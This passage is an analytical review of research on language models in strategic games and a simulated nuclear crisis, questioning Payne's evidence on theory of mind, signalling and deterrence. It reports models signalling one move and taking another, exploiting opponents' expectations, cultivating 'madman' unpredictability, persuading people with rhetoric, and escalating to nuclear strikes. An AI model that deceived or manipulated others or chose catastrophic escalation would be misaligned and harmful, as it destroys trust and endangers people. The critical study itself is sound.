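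The briefing also contained some of the answers. Payne writes that the models' descriptions of one another "emerged organically", and cites GPT-5.2's description of Gemini as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and of "dangerously high risk tolerance". But one side's briefing describes the rival leader as erratic and rates his risk tolerance "dangerously high", and GPT-5.2 even said that it was relying on the leadership profile. The program also labelled the opponent's past moves by whether they had matched its signals, so the models did not have to judge its credibility entirely for themselves. Claude's remark that GPT-5.2 had bluffed twice about nuclear posturing is better evidence because it draws on what happened in the game.

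The 2025 tournament provides stronger evidence on this point than the other experiment. Payne and Alloui-Cros say they asked the models for their reasoning but not for a view of the opponent. The models usually gave one anyway.

Payne took the models through the same three stages throughout, so he cannot separate what they would do anyway from what his questions prompted. That requires varying the prompt, as *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) does in a game where two players try to settle on the same word. One version of the prompt asks only for a choice, another asks the model to think step by step, and a third asks it to consider what the other player knows and will do.

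### Tests by other researchers

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found that the prompt can matter a lot. In their inspection game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an algorithm playing the employer chose whether to inspect. The algorithm anticipated the player's expectations. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.56 points a round, about level with the human players' 0.55.

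Better prediction cannot explain all of the improvement. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted the employer's choices worse than chance and still raised its score by more than half. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek had shirked in over 95 per cent of rounds, a pattern that is easy to exploit, so some of the gain probably came from varying their moves.

GPT-5 did well without the instruction. It matched humans in the inspection game and outperformed them in a version of rock-paper-scissors played against three algorithms. GPT-5 did better against the more sophisticated algorithms, while humans did slightly worse. These results support Payne's general view more strongly than his own forecasts do, because Sohail and colleagues compared the model with people and controlled how deeply its opponents reasoned.

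Strategists also need to change what other people believe, which requires more than prediction. Planning theory of mind is the ability to use a model of someone's beliefs to choose actions that will change those beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested this ability in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), using an extended version of MindGames, the persuasion game from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). In the game, a persuader wants a target to choose proposal A out of three. The target lacks some of the facts and at first prefers C. If it learns all the facts, it will choose B. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and not the rest, so the persuader has to work out which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

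In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. Humans did moderately well in both conditions. When the targets were people, o3 persuaded them more successfully than human persuaders did, although the advantage was statistically significant only when o3 could see what they knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relied on rhetoric, and a model can evidently influence people without first working out what they think.

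Payne's players were closer to the easier condition. They began with a profile of the rival leader, and the program recorded his broken promises for them. A real government would have to collect much of this information itself.

All these models are now out of date. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three quickly, and called for larger tournaments that would track behaviour from one generation to the next. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5.2, and includes the kind of baseline that Payne's study lacks. The game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places, much like the chimpanzees' matching game. The opponents were algorithms, so the researchers knew exactly what each one predicted the other player would do next.

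GPT-5.4 had to estimate that belief, as a probability, from the moves so far. It was typically off by about 16 percentage points, while giving the same answer every time would have been off by about 11. A player can do well in this game with poor estimates, because any forecast on the correct side of 50 per cent leads to the same move. Xie and colleagues conclude that good play is evidence of adaptation but not, by itself, of theory of mind. The same caution applies to GPT-5's success at rock-paper-scissors. However, the game has only two choices and no conversation, so it leaves out most of what a model could learn about an opponent from language.

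### Whether the written reasons drive the moves

Both of Payne's experiments rely on what the models wrote about their opponents. If a model chooses a move first and then makes up a reason for it, what it wrote reveals little about how it chose.

Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that a language model thinks by writing, and that their models wrote the reason before the move. Their best evidence comes from the tournament with the shortest matches, where Gemini almost always defected. Gemini once miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33 and then cooperated, which would have been sensible in a longer match. The wrong belief seems to have led to the wrong move, but this is a single case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might have produced a number that justified cooperating.

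They also report that after an opponent defected, the OpenAI models retaliated 76 per cent of the time when the reason they gave discussed the opponent, and never when it did not. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that retaliates will naturally mention the defection, and the looser classifier counted such a mention as modelling the opponent.

Payne points out that each model in the crisis simulation wrote its reflection and forecast before choosing a move, and that the program passed both texts word for word to the next stage. Claude also wrote that it would threaten all-out nuclear war but not start one, and it kept to that in every game. Payne admits that GPT-5.2 fits less well, because in open-ended games it described its worsening position accurately but kept making the same restrained moves.

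The order of the stages shows that the reasons could have influenced the moves. Testing whether they did would require changing the reasons and seeing whether the moves changed too. Xie and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5.4. When they replaced its estimates of the opponent's belief with the correct ones, the share of decisions in which it picked the best move rose from 67 to 96 per cent. Correct beliefs also led to better choices than shuffled ones, so the model was responding to their content. The test covered only 54 decisions, but it supports Payne's view that what a model reads before it chooses can affect the choice. Payne could run the same test in his simulation by replacing a model's forecast with a false one just before it decides.

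## Whether machines can signal, bluff and be deterred

A strategist who understands an opponent still has to influence him, usually with threats or promises. In 2019, when Payne still thought that machines had no human theory of mind, he wrote an essay about what might happen if machines made the threats. He called it *AI Arms and Influence*, after *Arms and Influence* (1966) by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining. Payne reused the title for his 2026 paper on the simulated nuclear crisis.

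### The car with artificial eyes

The essay begins with a self-driving concept car from Jaguar Land Rover, which has cartoon-like eyes above its front bumper. When a pedestrian is about to step into the road, the eyes turn towards her, although the car detects people with sensors on its roof. Payne thinks the purpose of the eyes is to create doubt. A pedestrian who knew the car would always stop could walk out whenever she liked, and if everyone did so, traffic would become chaotic. The eyes encourage her to treat the car like a human driver who has seen her and might not give way.

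Schelling asked how a leader could make a nuclear threat believable when carrying it out against an enemy able to retaliate would be suicidal. He proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader takes a step that could lead to war even if nobody chooses it. He imagined two people roped together on a clifftop. One can intimidate the other by dancing close to the edge, because a slip would kill them both. The accidents in Payne's simulation create this kind of risk. If each nuclear-level move has a 10 per cent chance of going further than intended, a player who makes ten of them has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident.

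Schelling also considered a threat that leaves nothing to chance. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The trick fails if the other driver doesn't see it, or has just done the same.

Payne then imagined a "Universal Schelling Machine", an AI that could escalate a military confrontation by itself. Its owner gives up control by switching it on, and nobody knows how far it will go. This should frighten an enemy, unless the enemy has switched on a similar machine. Payne expected the machine to theorise about its rival, "but not via human 'theory of mind'". He could not say when either machine would back down, since "they aren't intimidated, or fearful in the same way we are".

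The language models in the 2026 simulation reasoned about one another in much more human terms than Payne had expected. But, as he had feared, they seldom backed down when threatened.

### How often signals matched actions

Payne counts a player's signal and action as matching if they are within 50 points of each other on the escalation ladder.

| Model | Matched | Did more than signalled | Did less than signalled | Average gap |
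|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | +27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | −8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | +14 |

Claude's behaviour varied with the level of escalation. Below 200 points, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, it went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of cases, and above 500 points it did so in 60 per cent. Payne interprets this as a plan to build trust when little was at stake and exploit it later.

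In one of his examples, from turn 40 of a game against GPT-5.2, Claude signalled "Nuclear Posturing" (175 points), which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. It then chose "Strategic Nuclear Threat" (850 points), which means targeting the enemy's major cities and demanding surrender. The action was 675 points, or six rungs, above the signal.

This example doesn't show a long-term plan, because turn 40 was the last of the game and Claude could break its word without later consequences. Payne says Claude "explicitly acknowledged" its strategy, but the passage he quotes doesn't mention misleading GPT-5.2. It contains only Claude's claims that its position was catastrophic and that accepting the losses would invite challenges elsewhere. Claude's remark in *Shall we play a game?* about exploiting its rival's expectation of restraint is much better evidence. Payne writes that on that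 occasion Claude had signalled conventional action before a nuclear escalation.

The percentages by level also reveal less than they seem to, because Payne appears to have grouped the turns by action. A player who signals 350 every turn and then chooses 125, 350 or 575 at random will, on average, do what it signals. But if we group its turns by action, every low action falls short of the signal and every high one exceeds it, so the player seems to become treacherous as the stakes rise. Claude exceeded its signals more often than it fell short overall, so the grouping can't explain the whole pattern. Grouping the turns by signal would show how often Claude followed a moderate signal with a higher action.

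The 50-point allowance probably exaggerates the contrast as well. As with the forecasts, very different conventional moves can count as a match, while at most nuclear levels a difference of one rung counts as a mismatch.

### What a false signal can achieve

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, that he was surprised by how readily the models misled each other: "they could, and did, say one thing and do another". A mismatch between words and actions is deception only if the player is trying to create a false belief. It could also come from a change of mind or an accident. The blogger skyresearch, in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, objects that the prompt required a public signal and a separate private action every turn, so some of the mismatch may come from the format.

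A bigger problem is that Payne gives two incompatible accounts of when the opponent sees the signal. In one appendix, he says signals are the only way to communicate within a turn, and that opponents must decide whether to trust them before seeing the action. In the next, he says neither side sees the other's current signal before committing, and that signals become visible only on the following turn. The second account fits the rest of the design better, because the models chose their signals in the last of the three stages, after making their forecasts, and the record of an opponent's recent turns listed each signal with the action that followed.

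If the second account is right, a false signal could not mislead anyone about the move it accompanied. By the time GPT-5.2 could read that Claude had signalled nuclear posturing, it could also read what Claude had done. The signal could still affect Claude's reputation, but a reputation for honest signals is of little use if opponents always know whether a signal was true before they have to act on it.

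A record of restrained actions can still mislead, because an opponent who has seen ten cautious turns may expect an eleventh. Claude's remark about exploiting such an expectation referred to its "previous responses", not to its latest signal. Researchers could test whether models use signals to deceive by running the same crisis twice, once with signals that the opponent sees before moving and once with signals that are never shown to anyone else. A model that misstates its intentions equally often in both versions is probably not trying to mislead its opponent.

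Payne's main example of GPT-5.2's cunning has a different problem. In a crisis with a 20-turn deadline, he says, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns establishing a pattern of restraint and then exploited it. On turn 18 it threatened more than it did, signalling 350 but acting at only 80. For turn 19 he lists a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000, which is all-out nuclear war. But GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, as it signalled, and an accident raised the action to 1,000, so turn 19 was not a bluff.

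GPT-5.2 doesn't seem to have been relying on surprise either. It called its strike a "matching move" and expected Gemini to launch an expanded nuclear attack of its own. Gemini was badly surprised, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.2 planned the surprise. Payne leaves open whether the exploitation was intentional.

Conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") are a better test of signalling because they concern later turns, so the opponent can read the threat before deciding what to do. Payne counted 285 of them, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77, or 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, with similar success rates of 27 and 29 per cent.

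Payne argues that opponents learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats because it so often failed to act on them. Yet opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" in 51 per cent of their assessments, compared with 46 per cent for Claude and 26 per cent for Gemini. Payne explains this by saying they trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint. That explanation fits poorly with the question he gave them, which was whether the player followed through on its conditional threats.

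### Reputation and the "madman"

Opponents noticed when GPT-5.2's behaviour changed. In games without a deadline, its average action was worth 78 points and opponents rated its resolve highly credible 43 per cent of the time. In games with a deadline, these figures rose to 200 points and 67 per cent. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games, but only two of six with a deadline.

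Payne also claims that credibility can speed up a conflict, because two players who believe each other's threats may both escalate. His evidence is the game Claude played against itself, which reached nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 also found its copy highly credible, but their game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini found its copy much less credible, yet their game reached nuclear level on turn 1 and ended on turn 9. With one game per model and such different results, credibility doesn't convincingly explain how fast the games escalated.

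Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool on 29 per cent of its turns, Claude on 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 practically never. Payne compares this reasoning to President Nixon's "madman" strategy of appearing irrational to frighten opponents.

Some of this language came from the briefing. The profile of Premier Beta, one of the two leaders the models could play, describes him as unpredictable, "intuitive with bravado" and prone to dramatic gestures "but ultimately calculating", and as combining pragmatism with ideological fervour. Gemini wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a deliberate tool and that it could separate its public ideological fervour from its private pragmatic calculations. One remark that Payne quotes as an example of Gemini's thinking came from Claude when it was playing Premier Beta.

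Premier Beta's profile can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 also played Beta and hardly ever used madman language. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war while playing the other leader, President Alpha, whose profile describes him as cautious and deliberative. Much of the madman language seems to have come from Beta's profile, but the models differed in how readily they used it.

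The models came closest to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" when they reacted to accidents. After escalating by accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it now had a "madman" window, because its opponent might think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to exploit an accident in the same way. No model told its opponent that an accident was unintended, although the program prompted the models to consider doing so. Payne suggests that they may have judged ambiguity useful, or may be limited in how they communicate. If they preferred ambiguity, they accepted a serious risk that an opponent would mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate.

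### Whether nuclear threats deterred

Deterrence means using a threat to stop an opponent from doing something, and compellence means using one to make an opponent do something. Payne reports that opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, many of which were only threats. For actions of 450 points or more, where nuclear use begins, he gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in the appendix. The difference could be a single turn, since 5 of 28 is 18 per cent. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne gives 25 per cent as the rate after models used tactical nuclear weapons, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration".

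These figures don't establish that deterrence failed, because Payne doesn't say how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions. A rate of 10 per cent would suggest that nuclear threats made de-escalation more likely, while a rate of 40 per cent would suggest that they made it less likely.

De-escalation is also a poor measure of deterrence, because deterrence succeeds when an opponent who would have attacked does not. If each copy of GPT-5.2 had threatened the other on every turn of their 40-turn game and both had held steady, Payne's count of conditional threats would have included nearly 80 failures in the calmest game of the tournament.

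Payne concludes that nuclear weapons worked mainly as compellence, because they won territory. But each turn, the program automatically shifted the territorial balance towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. This resembles taking land by force more than persuading an opponent to hand it over.

### The weak nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some scholars attribute this to a taboo, a moral norm that goes beyond the fear of retaliation. Payne found little sign of such a taboo in the models. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one player took an action worth 450 points or more, which he counts as tactical nuclear use. This category is too broad because it includes the 850- and 950-point actions, in which a player only threatens a strategic attack.

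The 95 per cent figure is also a share of games rather than moves. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model took such actions in at most 11 per cent of its moves. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, two of them because of accidents. The post objects that accidents could only escalate an action, and that Payne included these escalations in his totals for the models' behaviour. He wrote that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach all-out war, though it never chose to.

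The models distinguished between battlefield nuclear weapons and the destruction of cities. GPT-5.2 said it was avoiding population centres even when it ordered several nuclear strikes. Gemini, however, threatened to attack population centres.

Payne offers two main explanations for the models' lack of restraint. The first is that models lack fear, as he suggested in 2019. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened in 1962, and people have seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas a model reasons about nuclear war abstractly, even if it has absorbed some emotion through language. The second is that the human record is short. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, so although every crisis between nuclear powers so far has ended without their use, the taboo may be more fragile than it seems. The second explanation gives a reason to expect less restraint from humans, but it doesn't explain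 why the models showed so little.

The rules of the game suggest a third explanation. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and a lead of five points won the game outright. In Claude's game against itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. Two turns later it chose 850 while the other chose 350, and it won. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the scoring may explain it, since a player who made concessions while its opponent escalated would have lost ground even faster.

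The scoring also rewarded first use. Threats of a strategic attack counted as only 350 points until someone had taken an action worth at least 450, after which they counted in full. Nuclear strikes damaged both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. These rules would have given even a player who felt fear a reason to escalate.

Some scenarios also pushed the models toward using nuclear weapons. In one, Gemini was told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and it chose all-out nuclear war. Another scenario mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. According to a complaint posted with the public code, Payne's prompt for the games with deadlines also told the models that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools".

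Payne anticipates the related criticism that the Cold War setting led the models to imitate Cold War behaviour. He replies that a recognisable setting lets them use what they know, and that each model played both sides without losing its distinctive style. He also notes that the same profiles and scenarios produced very different behaviour, including rapid escalation to nuclear war, which never happened during the Cold War. This is a good argument that the models differ, but it doesn't show how willing any of them would be to use nuclear weapons under other rules, because all three played under rules that rewarded escalation.

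Payne's study doesn't compare the models with people, as skyresearch rightly objects. People who know they are playing a game might also use nuclear weapons to win it. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Their finding supports Payne's view, although they tested older models in a different scenario.

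In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract scenarios like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gave his model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. But Keay gives no figures, and he required the model to weigh escalation against restraint, which may have made it more cautious.

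Despite these differences, Keay and Payne agree on when nuclear weapons tend to appear. In Keay's simulations, they appeared when a side was about to lose a conventional war, well before its survival was at stake. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was about to lose a contest for mineral deposits on the final turn. It used a nuclear weapon, writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".
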